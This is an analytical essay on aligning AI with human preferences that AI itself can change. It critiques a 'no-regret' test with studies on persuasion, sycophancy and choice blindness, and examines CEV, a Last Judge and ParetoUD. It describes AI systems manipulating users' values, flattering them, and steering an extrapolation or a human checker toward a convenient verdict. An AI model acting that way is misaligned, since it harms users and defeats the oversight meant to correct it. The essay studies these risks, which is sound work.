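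### When a harm counts only if someone regrets it

The instructions for classifying conversations treat beliefs differently from values and actions. A user who becomes convinced of something false counts as harmed whether or not they regret it. Taking on a new value counts as harm only if the user later regrets or disowns it and connects this with the AI's influence. Just saying they have been questioning their values lately isn't enough. The rule for actions is similar, and unclear cases are marked "unknown".

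The difference makes sense, because a belief can be false whatever the believer thinks of it. If a user comes to believe that a dead person is alive and stalking them, a classifier can mark the belief as false even if the user still holds it, but it can't check a value this way. People also learn from conversations, and the instructions rightly exclude "genuine moral learning", in which someone thinks about the AI's view and feels that their new position represents their values. Without some sign of regret, the classifier would have to judge which values were authentically the user's, which Sharma and colleagues think each person has to discover for themselves.

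But the rule leaves out people who approve of how the AI influenced them. Alice, whose assistant soothed away her worries about her diet, would probably count as a success, because the instructions list "clarity or relief" about a new perspective among the signs of legitimate development. So although the study found no distorted value judgments in 1.5 million conversations, we can infer little from that about how many people took on values they would once have rejected.

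Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that finding zero cases isn't evidence that there are none, because users may regret something without telling the chatbot or take years to notice what happened to them. Following people for longer would help with both problems, but not with a user whose approval is sincere and permanent, since under the no-regret test nothing has gone wrong.

The study could count fewer cases of regret even as the influence got worse. Suppose an AI talks 1,000 people into values they would have rejected, 100 of them regret it, and ten tell the AI, so the study counts ten cases. If a more persuasive AI did the same to 2,000 people, but only ten regretted it and one told the AI, the count would fall by 90% while the number of people influenced doubled.

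The rule also explains much of the pattern in the ratings. The researchers acknowledge that conversations involving distorted values or actions got few thumbs-up largely because the selection required users to express regret. Only the conversations involving false beliefs were selected without that requirement, and they scored above average.

### Decisions that change while ratings stay the same

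An experiment can measure influence without relying on anyone to report it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 American investors to rank three anonymized drug companies as long-term investments, discuss them with a chatbot, and rank them again. The companies were real, and no ranking was clearly correct. The researchers had assigned the chatbot a ranking in advance, and it argued for that ranking as if it were its own opinion. For half the participants, it connected its arguments to facts about their lives, such as their job, income and household. The evidence was the same for everyone.

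Of the people who heard the personalized arguments, 59% changed their ranking, compared with 35% of the others. The personalized group also moved further toward the chatbot's ranking. Yet both groups rated the chatbot about the same on response quality, correctness, intelligence, likeability, two kinds of trust, and whether they would use it again. A follow-up analysis suggested that any difference was smaller than 0.4 standard deviations for six of these seven measures, but it was inconclusive about whether personalization had made the chatbot slightly less likeable.

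Asked how much the chatbot had influenced them, these participants averaged 5.20 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.46 for the others, so they did notice something. Their answers to questions about the chatbot itself didn't reveal this. People can also feel influenced without minding it. The experiment didn't ask participants whether they wished they had spoken to a different chatbot, which is closer to what the no-regret test depends on.

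Doubting the advice didn't protect people much either. Participants who started out further from the chatbot's ranking tended to judge it less correct, but they also moved further toward it, partly because they had more room to move.

The experiment was mild, since nobody invested real money and participants made their second ranking right after a conversation of at most ten minutes. Personalization also had no detectable effect on their 0-to-100 ratings of how likely they were to invest in each company, so it may have changed little beyond the order of three close options. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) tested financial and emotional decisions in which some options were clearly better for the participant than others. People who talked to a manipulative AI agent came to rate the best option lower and the harmful ones higher, but they judged the manipulative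 agents about as sound and informative as the others.

### How much people change their minds anyway

Some of these people would have changed their answers without any AI. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2026 AAAI conference on AI) measured how often this happens with a moral question. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Each session had 60 such pairs, six of which came up twice in every session, with the details reordered so that people wouldn't remember them. The analysis covers the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, over up to two weeks.

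On average, people changed their answer to the same pair of patients between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved many trade-offs. Some seem to have considered fewer facts about the patients over time, while others just fluctuated. The answers alone don't show whether someone had thought harder or was tired. The analysis excludes about a thousand people who missed sessions or failed attention checks, and who may well have been less consistent.

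People sometimes change their minds without any AI influence, which makes that influence harder to measure. In the investment experiment, about 27% of participants changed their ranking of the companies after talking to a chatbot that didn't personalize anything. No group ranked the companies twice without talking to a chatbot, so we can't tell how many of these people it persuaded. The 24-point effect of personalization is more reliable because the researchers assigned people to the two versions at random, so ordinary changes of mind should be about equally common in both groups.

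Unstable preferences are also a problem for the no-regret test, because a person who now prefers the other option counts as regretting the choice. If each of 100 people has a 6% chance of answering differently the next time, the chance that all 100 stand by their first answer is about 0.2%. A strict test that required all of them to do so would fail nearly every choice of this kind, however good the choice was. An AI that had to pass it would have a reason to make people's opinions more stable, even when those people were only wavering.

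### Flattery that people welcome

Chatbots often agree with users without good reason, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues studied its effects over three weeks. They randomly assigned 1,364 people in the United States to a chatbot that supported their views, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day.

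Users of the flattering chatbot felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than users of the neutral one. By the end they were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than the neutral chatbot's users (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with other people. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had registered this measure in advance as exploratory.

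These users would find it hard to regret the effect on their social lives because none of them could see it. It shows up only as a difference between the averages of two groups. A man who finds his friends a little less satisfying than he did three weeks ago can think of many explanations, and he is unlikely to suspect the chatbot that makes him feel so well understood. He can therefore have no regret about the influence without approving of it.

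Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 other people try all three chatbots, without labels, and choose which one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the flattering one, mostly because they felt it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They had tried the alternatives, so their choice is better evidence than a rating of one chatbot by itself. But they chose after short conversations, before any effect on their friendships could have appeared.

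Flattery can also harm people who never used the chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants discussed a real past conflict with either a flattering or a non-flattering AI. Those with the flattering AI rated themselves about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. The no-regret test has an advantage over user ratings here because it would, in principle, include the other person in the conflict.

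Users aren't always more satisfied with a more flattering chatbot. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared a baseline chatbot with an objective version and two sycophantic ones. The baseline had the highest average satisfaction, at 4.41. The objective version scored 3.76, and users also trusted it less than the baseline. Users seem to have disliked objectivity more than they enjoyed extra flattery, so a developer who relied on their ratings would still have a reason to avoid the objective version.

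Ratings can also reflect things other than what an AI did. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) asked people whether they wanted to talk to an AI or a human, then gave some of them the partner they hadn't picked. The AI was rated higher than humans mainly by people who had chosen it, even though it was no more empathetic with them than with people who had wanted a human. Talking to the AI also shifted people's preferences, even if they hadn't chosen it.

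### Objecting in general and approving in particular

Writing assistants allow a more direct comparison between what people say they object to and what they accept. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals. An AI then wrote its own version of each paragraph, based on the writer's notes, full text or rating of the proposal, and the writer could edit it until it reflected their opinion. Writers edited only 23% of the AI's versions. They preferred the AI's version to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better.

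About 10,000 readers then rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI. The AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale. Most writers didn't want this. When asked how acceptable it would be for an AI to make their views seem more extreme, writers gave an average answer of 35 out of 100.

Röttger and colleagues repeated the study with 669 new writers to test whether the original writers had not noticed the distortion. They warned some of the new writers that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme, but the warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI's text or preferred it. The researchers therefore think ignorance is an unlikely explanation, and that writers may accept some distortion in return for clearer prose. But a general warning may not help someone see the distortion in a particular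 paragraph they have just read and agreed with.

In a later experiment, the researchers reduced the distortion by using a reward model to choose among several AI drafts. Writers then accepted the AI's text less often, so an AI optimized only for acceptance would have an incentive to keep the distortion.

These writers object in general to AI making them sound more extreme, but when shown a paragraph that does so, they say it's what they think. This makes it unclear which judgment should count. The no-regret test uses the second, because it is based on how people judge the particular outcome they got. The general objection is much closer to a meta-preference, and it affects the test's result only if it changes how the writers rank the outcomes.

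The study measured how readers perceived the writers' opinions, so it didn't establish that those opinions had changed. Other research suggests that AI can change users' opinions. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues in which a biased writing assistant affected users' attitudes, and warning users about the bias didn't eliminate the effect.

People can also be wrong about what they want from AI writing help. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people pairs of email-writing situations and asked which email they would rather have an AI draft. Across 750 comparisons, people tended to choose the email that would take more effort to write. On average, they ranked urgency as the most important factor, but it didn't predict their choices. A simple rule based on what people said mattered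 to them predicted 57.7% of their choices, while one based on their behaviour predicted 61.3%.

The study shows how people's explanations for their choices can shift afterwards. Participants mentioned urgency in about 20% of the reasons they gave while choosing, but in 66% of their reflections at the end. A survey about regret would have to rely on similar reflections. However, the study was small, effort came a close second in participants' own rankings, and no AI influenced them.

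### Defending choices one did not make

People sometimes don't notice when someone changes their choice, and will defend a choice they didn't make. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the classic experiments, Petter Johansson and colleagues had people choose between two faces, secretly swapped the faces, and asked people to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they often gave detailed and confident reasons for preferring the face they had rejected.

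Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice when their choices are swapped in the kind of task that developers use to train chatbots. Fifty people chose the better of two AI replies and then explained each choice on a new page. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected reply as the one they had chosen. Participants detected 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One person had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the page instead showed the other reply, which wrongly says that Lucifer is a planet, the person praised it as specific and accurate.

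Some participants may have noticed the swaps and kept quiet. About 40% showed some awareness of them, and some explanations matched the reply the person had originally chosen. Participants also had little reason to care about the replies, which were unfamiliar texts, and they couldn't see both while explaining their choice. According to Wu, when the subject is their own moral or political attitudes, people notice many more swaps at the time, between a third and a half, but still miss at least half.

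The swaps can also change what people want. Wu describes earlier experiments in which people's later choices favoured the faces they wrongly believed they had picked. In others, secretly reversing people's answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote. This suggests another way to prevent regret. Fred's helper might not need to argue him out of wanting a diamond if it could make him believe he had asked for the empty box. The methods psychologists have used so far probably wouldn't work for something Fred cares about that much. They seem more likely to work for the many smaller choices an assistant handles for people, who may barely remember making them.

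### What low regret leaves open

These studies cover short periods. The kidney study lasted up to two weeks and the flattery study three. The longest follow-up Rahman and colleagues mention is two months, for an experiment in which conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%. No study seems to have followed people after an AI made a lasting change to what they want and asked them years later whether they approve.

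A long-term study of how AI influence affects users' preferences and regret would be difficult to run. Developers replace their models within months, so participants couldn't use the same AI throughout. The researchers would need a comparison group that the AI hadn't influenced, which would be hard to find because ChatGPT alone had over 800 million weekly users in late 2025. They would also have to record what people wanted at the start, since people's memories of that might change along with their preferences.

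Even a long study that found almost no regret would be hard to interpret, because AI influence is sometimes good for people. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that talking to an AI moved people's choices toward the considerations the AI raised and made people more accurate on tasks with a right answer. People who gave up a conspiracy theory after talking to an AI are also better informed than they were, so it would be appropriate for them to have no regrets.

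Regret is most informative when people want the same thing throughout and can see whether they got it. This is often true of money. Rahman and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly a third of the Americans who had followed financial advice from generative AI said it had hurt their finances. Those people wanted money both before and after they took the advice.

Regret rates may not distinguish good advice from bad, however, when the advice is about relationships, where Sharma and colleagues found the highest rate of risky conversations. For example, two chatbots might each advise 10,000 people about their marriages, and five years later 3% of each chatbot's users might wish they had never asked. Thumbs-up ratings could be identical too, even if one chatbot had helped people understand their partners while the other had taught them to expect less, much as the widows in Sen's health survey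 may have learned to expect less of their health. A comparison group would show that both chatbots had changed people, but not which change was good. To determine that, researchers would need to know what the users had wanted from marriage before they asked, how each chatbot changed their minds, and how their marriages were going by some measure other than their own approval.

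## Asking judges the AI has not influenced

If people's approval is weak evidence because an AI may have produced it, designers could ask somebody else. They would still compare the goal they chose with its alternatives, but by the preferences of a judge whom the AI can't change. In the test's formula, the repair replaces uᵢ(x | a), person i's ranking after choice a, with uᵢ(x | J), where J is some version of person i whose preferences stay the same whatever the designers choose. Choice a now passes if, for every person i and every available alternative b,

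uᵢ(a | J) ≥ uᵢ(b | J).

Under this rule, a helper gains nothing by talking Fred out of wanting diamonds if the judge is a version of Fred who still wants them. The rule also handles Bykvist's marriage case, in which a person regrets whichever life they lead, because a judge with one fixed ranking of a finite set of options always has at least one favourite. It doesn't resolve the case of Dennis, who wants to own the world, because people can still disagree with each other.

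The hard part is choosing the judge.

### People as they are now

Designers could use people's preferences from before the AI starts. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* calls this the initial-reward objective. If θ₀ is a person's state of mind at the start, the AI maximizes the total score of its actions by that state:

R(a₀ | θ₀) + R(a₁ | θ₀) + R(a₂ | θ₀) + …

As Bob's scores showed, this protects him if he starts in his natural state. It would also have protected Alice, who began by asking for help to live more healthily.

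But the result depends on the state people are in when the AI starts. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to show him conspiracy theories at every step. If he later returns to his natural state by chance and wants the AI to stop, the AI will carry on and turn him back into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking people again from time to time may not help, because if the AI has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist, he will say that he wants more conspiracy theories.

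Their cooking game shows that lock-in can happen without persuasion. A person who cares only about carrying soups wanders into a corner of the kitchen with onions. He could easily put one in the pot on his way back, which would help the team's score. But handling onions would make him like them, and he would then carry fewer soups, which his original self would count as a loss. A robot that serves his original taste therefore blocks the onions to keep that taste from changing, whereas the robot that aimed for his later enjoyment blocked the plates to change it.

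Lock-in matters more when people start out with preferences that harm them. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose developers record a patient's wants at the first session and train it to satisfy them over many conversations. If the patient begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, this training gives the chatbot an incentive to encourage them, even if he would soon have begun to question them on his own.

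### Derek the poet

An AI that serves people's original preferences can still have a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, the greatest ambition of a man named Derek is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will find that he hates the life.

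By Derek's initial preferences, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there. Once he is a poet, he scores each step at −10 under his new preferences, for a total of −10,000 after 1,000 steps. The assistant isn't penalized for this, because only the ambitious Derek's scores count. Carroll and colleagues point out that making the later unhappiness more severe, by any amount, would not change what the AI does.

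The original no-regret test would do better in this case. Derek the poet wishes the assistant had left him alone, so pushing him into poetry fails the test. If designers don't ask the people who have lived with the result, they protect the answer from manipulation but lose the most direct evidence of whether the result is good.

Some people might side with the young Derek, who knew that poetry might make him miserable and wanted it anyway. Plenty of admirable lives have involved more achievement than enjoyment. But it's hard to see why the assistant should keep pushing him for decades after he has changed his mind. A modified objective has the AI consult the person's current preferences at every step, so it would encourage Derek only until he came to dislike poetry. That is better for Derek, but the same AI would keep showing Bob conspiracy theories if he already believed them when it started.

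### Whether the past should have a veto

Giving present people the final say is also troubling for a whole society. Yudkowsky raises the problem when he considers letting the programmers look at the future their AI would bring about before they commit to it. He compares America in 1800 with America in 2000, and the problem applies even to people who were on the right side of the main moral question of their time. Abolitionists would have been glad to see slavery gone, but he thinks most of them would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. With a veto over the future, they might have blocked the reform they were fighting for.

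Yudkowsky expects even a good future to horrify us, because people will have made moral progress that we haven't. A bad future would horrify us too. If nearly every future would shock present people, their shock is weak evidence of whether a future is good or bad, just as approval is weak evidence when an AI can get people to approve of anything.

However, people can object to an outcome and still accept a way of reaching it. An American of 1800 who would have hated the America of 2000 might still have agreed that the country should change its laws when its citizens heard the arguments and changed their minds. He might have objected much more strongly if he learned that somebody had drugged the citizens to change their minds. This suggests looking for a judge who has developed beyond present people, but by a process they could accept.

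### People as they would have become without the AI

People's preferences change even if no AI interferes, so designers could consult the people who would have existed in that case. Carroll and colleagues call this the natural-shifts objective. The course that people's preferences would take without the AI is the baseline. Since nobody can predict it with certainty, the AI weighs each possible state of mind θ by its probability:

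Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | no AI influence) × R(aₜ | θ).

Suppose a woman left to herself has a 70% chance of coming to love solitude and a 30% chance of coming to love company. She would value a cabin in the woods at +10 in the first case and −20 in the second. The AI gives the option of providing the cabin a score of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = +1, so it slightly favours doing so. It can't raise this score by making her fonder of solitude, because the probabilities describe what would have happened without its influence.

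This objective allows for moral progress. An AI built in 1800 would have been judged by the Americans of 2000 for what it did in 2000, as long as it predicted them correctly. The AI also wouldn't turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, since he would never have become one without it.

But people can develop badly even without an AI's influence. Arbital gives this as one reason not to ask what civilization would think in a thousand years. Even if the AI did nothing, people might try to modify their own brains and accidentally leave themselves in permanent bliss, which would make them no better as judges than the rats with the pleasure button.

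Less dramatic cases are probably more common. The malnourished women Nussbaum met in Andhra Pradesh became angry only after a government programme reached them. If an AI had been the only source of such a programme, the women in the baseline would still not have considered themselves malnourished. The AI could give them clean water if they valued it, but their judgment would give it no reason to help them see what else they lacked. Carroll and colleagues object more generally that the objective forgoes AI that helps people improve their preferences beyond what they would have managed alone.

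The baseline judges also have no experience of what the AI does. In the clickbait example, people who never saw the headlines never become disillusioned with the website. They still think clickbait sounds appealing, so an AI that follows their preferences will keep serving it. Similarly, without the assistant's encouragement, Derek never tries poetry and never loses his ambition to be a poet. An assistant that follows this Derek's preferences therefore pushes the actual Derek into poetry, just as it would under the initial-reward objective.

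The meaning of "without the AI" is also unclear. Carroll and colleagues assume that some action counts as doing nothing, but admit that it can be hard to identify in practice. A website, for example, has to show its users something. In the clickbait example they treat ordinary news as the default, a choice they describe as somewhat arbitrary. Researchers have approximated a baseline for recommender systems, partly by simulating users, but doing so for a superintelligence would be much harder. If its designers had not launched it, somebody else might have launched another, and the baseline would then include people influenced by a rival AI. After a century or so, only the AI itself might be able to estimate what the world would have been like without it, and nobody could check the estimate because that world never existed.

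### Idealized people

The alternative is to improve the judge on purpose. Carroll and colleagues call any scheme that evaluates everything by one chosen state of mind, θ*, a privileged-reward objective, and they list CEV as an example. They see nothing wrong with this if the chosen judge leads to good behaviour, but they doubt whether anyone can identify such a judge for a complicated setting.

CEV has a definite advantage against regret prevention. Yudkowsky describes the calculation as an approximation to upgrading each existing person's mind by adding knowledge, letting the person think for a year, and seeing what they believe after growing up for fifty years. The AI predicts these changes without carrying them out. If it considered soothing everyone into contentment, the plan would pass the no-regret test because the contented people would be the judges. CEV's judges are instead extrapolated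 from people as they were before anyone soothed them, so the AI can't change the starting point by altering the real population later.

If E is the extrapolation, the judge is J = E(θ₀), which does not contain the AI's action a. Yudkowsky insists, for a related reason, that the extrapolation start from the person's current self. It has to "climb the mountain of your volition from the foothills of your current self". When someone suggested that the AI should find and follow the wisest wishes, he answered that it would first need somebody's idea of wisdom.

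Idealizing people from the past also makes them less likely to veto later changes. An American of 1800 who knew more and had thought longer might welcome abolition and much of what followed. As a safeguard, Yudkowsky proposes that the stranger an idealized person becomes to us, the more weight the AI should give to their warnings and the less to their positive instructions. If our distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, he thinks this would be a poor reason to fill present people's lives with cheesecake but a good reason to stop them destroying the cheesecakes they have. By the time he published the essay, he had decided that this rule might not belong in the initial design, because requiring too much agreement could make early mistakes hard to correct.

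But this defence blocks only the simple form of regret prevention. The AI can't change the verdict by changing real people, but the idealized judges might want it to change those people anyway. They might decide that humanity would be better off without envy. An AI that removed envy would be shaping preferences on a vast scale with its judges' approval. Some people would welcome this, as Ted the smoker welcomed losing his craving, and others would be appalled. Carroll and colleagues also note that Derek's problem can arise with any fixed judge, since the surest way to satisfy an ideal Derek may be to change the actual Derek into someone miserable.

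Real people might therefore go on wishing that the designers had chosen differently. Yudkowsky accepts that people may disagree with the result, and says he would have no obligation to change his own opinions to match it. He guesses that the AI should neither argue with humanity nor display its reasoning, because people ought to work out their own philosophies. An idealized judge who cared about people's regrets would count those regrets against a goal. Still, passing the repaired test doesn't guarantee that nobody will spend eternity wishing for something else, which was the appeal of the original standard.

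An AI would also need a way to find out what idealized people want. Carroll and colleagues compare CEV with ideal observer theory, a view in ethics that evaluates things as a perfectly informed and impartial person would. The philosopher Roderick Firth required this observer to be omniscient. No real person can reach that state, so the AI has to infer what the ideal person would think from what imperfect people say and do. To do that, it needs to separate their wishes from their mistakes. A system that watches a weak chess player and assumes he is good at getting what he wants will conclude that he is trying to lose. It avoids this conclusion only if it already has some account of how people go wrong, which behaviour alone can't supply in general. Great intelligence would help the AI predict what someone would say after fifty more years of thought, but the answer could depend on how those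 years went, and intelligence wouldn't settle which version to use.

### When the judge's answer depends on itself

The equation J = E(θ₀) does not show a difficulty that Yudkowsky admitted in 2004. CEV is supposed to take account of a future that its own output will shape, which he calls the order-of-evaluation problem.

If the extrapolation leaves the AI out, the judges are people who matured in a world that will not exist, and they resemble the baseline judges who have never seen clickbait. If it puts the AI in, the judges depend on what the AI does, which in turn depends on what the judges say. We can write V(a) for what extrapolated people would tell the AI to do if they grew up in a world where it did a. A consistent answer is then an action for which

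V(a) = a.

Bob has two consistent answers, since at every step he endorses whichever treatment the AI has given him, and the equation gives no way to choose between them. The person in Bykvist's marriage case has no consistent answer, because they would always ask for the life they didn't get. Yudkowsky has a similar example of someone who wouldn't want a banana if he got one and would complain if he didn't get one. He calls this "muddle", and wants the AI to give muddled wishes less weight.

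His partial solution is to proceed in rounds. The AI starts with what present people mean by wisdom and works out what a somewhat wiser version of them would mean by it. It repeats this with each new definition until the definition stops changing, and tracks how far it has moved from the people it started with. This isn't circular, because each round uses only the result of the previous one. The AI also didn't produce the definition it starts from.

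However, an answer that has stopped changing isn't necessarily a good one. The influenced Bob is stable, and so is a population that has come to think wisdom means not asking questions. Yudkowsky recognises that different reasonable definitions of what people want, each refining itself in this way, might settle on different outcomes, each the best by its own standard. He suggests that the AI could survey these outcomes to see whether one obviously stands out. If several are acceptable, he doesn't much mind which one humanity gets, as long as it is a nice place to live.

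That attitude is reasonable if all the endpoints are good, but the designers need some standard besides self-approval to know that they are. Without one, they are in the same position as Bykvist's philosopher, who will prefer whichever career he takes up. When the choice is about a superintelligence's goal, one of the endpoints might be terrible in ways that the people living there have learned not to notice.

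### Persuasion inside the extrapolation

Idealized people change their minds by learning and hearing arguments, and the result may depend on which arguments they hear first. Yudkowsky imagines asking what sort of AI a version of Fred would build if he were a hunter-gatherer who had never heard of artificial intelligence. This Fred would need years of education before he could understand the question, and Yudkowsky concedes that slightly different histories would produce Freds who build different AIs.

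An AI that could choose among those histories could also choose which Fred to consult. Suppose it runs a million versions of his education and reports the one in which he approves of whatever is easiest to provide. It would then have manipulated an imaginary Fred instead of the real one. This is easier in some ways, because the AI can start again whenever he objects and no bystander would see it. The AI would have a reason to do this if it gained from a convenient verdict.

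Yudkowsky's design removes some of that reason. He wants the AI to treat the extrapolation as a question of fact and estimate the whole range of answers Fred might reach, instead of picking one. If the million Freds disagree, the AI should report the disagreement and leave the matter open. If too many questions end this way, it should shut down safely rather than guess. Designers could strengthen this safeguard by training the part of the AI that predicts Fred only on accuracy, so that it gains nothing from an easy answer. They would have difficulty verifying that this had worked, since nobody can observe the Fred it is predicting.

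Even an accurate predictor has to be told which influences to include. Yudkowsky suggests that people's idealized wishes might exclude some social forces, such as a search for the most appealing trashy television. Presumably they would also exclude a speaker charismatic enough to convince Fred of anything. But if Fred may hear good arguments and not hypnotic ones, somebody has to decide which are which. Designers would then have to tell legitimate changes from illegitimate ones, which they had hoped to avoid by consulting a judge the AI could not influence.

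An honest extrapolation may also leave some questions unanswered. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) argues that people can't forever aim to approximate the self they would become in ideal conditions. They have to actively create themselves, often now. If he is right, some questions about what a person wants have no answer for an AI to discover until that person chooses. Whether Derek should be a poet may be one of them, if he could reasonably become either sort of person.

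CEV can accommodate this to some extent, because it leaves options open where people's wishes diverge. Yudkowsky also warns against relying on it too much. If people stop inventing their own philosophies and always ask their extrapolated selves, those selves may one day reply that asking is the only method they know. But every question the AI leaves open goes back to real people, who will be living with a superintelligence when they answer it. An idealized judge can therefore give less protection the more often Carlsmith's point applies.

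### A Last Judge who may only stop the AI

Because an extrapolation can fail in these ways, someone might want a human to check the result before it takes effect. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would see the predicted outcome and return a single bit, 1 to proceed or 0 to stop. The judge could not ask for changes.

He restricts the judge so severely for two reasons. If programmers could adjust the result until they liked it, they would be deciding humanity's future themselves, which CEV is meant to prevent. But if nobody checks the result, an error in the design could destroy everything. Arbital illustrates both dangers with ancient Greeks who build an AI to follow their extrapolated wishes. If they look at the future it plans, they may be horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle and override it. If they refuse on principle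 to look, they may miss a mistake that turns the world into paperclips. Arbital suggests that the judge, a volunteer, might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that the judge can't leak details that would help the programmers steer the result.

If programmers could keep submitting new designs until they got a future they liked, the off switch would let them steer the outcome. Yudkowsky would allow them about three tries, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58). Sixteen tries would give them four bits. More tries also make it more likely that a bad design will pass. Arbital warns that after a dozen failures, the attempt that finally passes will probably be the first one whose remaining flaws are all hidden. If every design is bad and the judge independently catches each one 90% of the time, the chance that one gets through is 1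 − 0.9³, or about 27%, with three tries and about 81% with sixteen.

Arbital also describes a check that doesn't depend on one person's nerves. The AI would work out what everyone's idealized wishes recommend, then let the idealized wishes of the people who contributed to the project vote yes or no on the result. The vote guards against the possibility that 90% of humanity, even after idealization, would be happy to create artificial people and hurt them. If the vote is no, the AI repeats the calculation without the parts of people that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had the power to. If the second result is also voted down, the AI shuts down. The vote favours the contributors, though Arbital limits their advantage by letting them block an outcome but not design one.

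A Last Judge could be quite good at catching crude regret prevention, because the judge lives before the AI has changed anyone and would surely stop a future in which everybody lies sedated in bed. Alice's case would be harder. A judge looking at a world full of people like her would find them cheerful, articulate and able to explain why they no longer worry about their health. To see what went wrong, the judge would need to know what those people used to want and how they stopped wanting it, but the AI would choose what goes in the summary. Limiting the judge to one bit restricts the judge's power over the future, but the AI can still influence the judge. Arbital also mentions the danger that a predicted future could contain material that directly hacks the mind of whoever looks at it.

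The judge also restores a weaker form of the past's veto. Yudkowsky imagines a future society that lets infants follow their own undeveloped wills, so that they grow into something other than human adults. The Last Judge sees weeping parents, reads sage justifications in moral philosophy, and has to decide whether to shut the AI down. He doesn't expect this particular future, but he says that if he wrote down ten such questions, he would not get ten correct answers. He left the question of whether a Last Judge is necessary to later theory.

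### Every self a person could become

Designers who can't decide which version of a person to trust could require all of them to agree. Carroll and colleagues call a policy *unambiguously desirable* if every state of mind the person could reach would rate it at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. With EU_θ(π) for the total score that someone in state θ expects from policy π, the condition is

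EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every reachable θ.

Doing nothing always satisfies this condition, so the condition alone would permit a useless AI even where a helpful one was possible. Their ParetoUD objective therefore also requires the AI to choose a Pareto efficient policy from those that meet the condition. A policy is Pareto efficient if no other permitted policy is better by some self's standards and at least as good by all the others'.

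Only the direction of each self's preference matters to this objective, so it doesn't require comparing how strongly natural Bob and influenced Bob feel. Either could multiply all his numbers by a thousand without changing the result.

In Bob's case, this permits the AI only to do nothing. If the AI shows him conspiracy theories k times, natural Bob scores this at −100k and influenced Bob scores it at +100k, while both score doing nothing at 0. The policy is permitted only if −100k ≥ 0, so k must be zero. Showing him one occasionally at random is also ruled out. With a 1% chance at each of three steps, natural Bob's expected score is −3, still below 0.

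Most people will be glad that ParetoUD makes the AI leave Bob alone, but Diana's case has the same structure, so ParetoUD also prevents the personal trainer from ever nudging her off the couch. The table shows the best policy in each of Carroll and colleagues' examples under three of the objectives, with Bob starting in his natural state and Diana starting tired.

| Whose preferences count | Bob | Diana | Derek | Clickbait |
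|---|---|---|---|---|
| The initial self | Leave him alone | Leave her alone | Push him into poetry | Show it |
| The self without AI influence | Leave him alone | Leave her alone | Push him into poetry | Show it |
| Every reachable self (ParetoUD) | Leave him alone | Leave her alone | Leave him alone | Show ordinary news |

ParetoUD allows the AI to act when people's possible selves agree enough. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher would each prefer their own career, but all of Taylor's possible selves think that staying undecided is the worst outcome. The AI may therefore persuade Taylor to take up either career. ParetoUD doesn't specify which, so Taylor's career may depend on how the AI breaks ties.

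Agreement among a person's selves can also permit influence that looks harmful. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, which he scores at −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. By making him anxious about dehydration, the AI can get him to aim for three, so that he drinks two. His original self scores this at 0, but his new self, who is anxious and still falling short, scores it at −5. ParetoUD permits the change because the anxious Charlie would also rather drink two units than one. Both selves rate how much Charlie drinks, but neither rates whether the AI should have made him anxious. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly express such meta-preferences, and they find it hard to say whether this policy is acceptable.

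For a superintelligence, the condition would usually be far too strict, because the number of selves with a veto grows with the AI's power to change people. Suppose the AI could turn Fred into someone who hates diamonds, although it has no intention of doing so. That diamond-hater is one of Fred's reachable selves, and he would rather the AI did nothing than give him the diamond. A very persuasive AI could probably produce someone who objects to almost any kindness, so the condition would permit less as the AI became more capable. Adding idealized selves who could never exist in practice would make this worse, because each of them would get a veto too.

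Designers could count only the selves that would arise under the policy in question or if the AI did nothing. Fred would then get his diamond. But the person's current self would still be a judge and could block any change they dislike, as an American of 1800 might have done.

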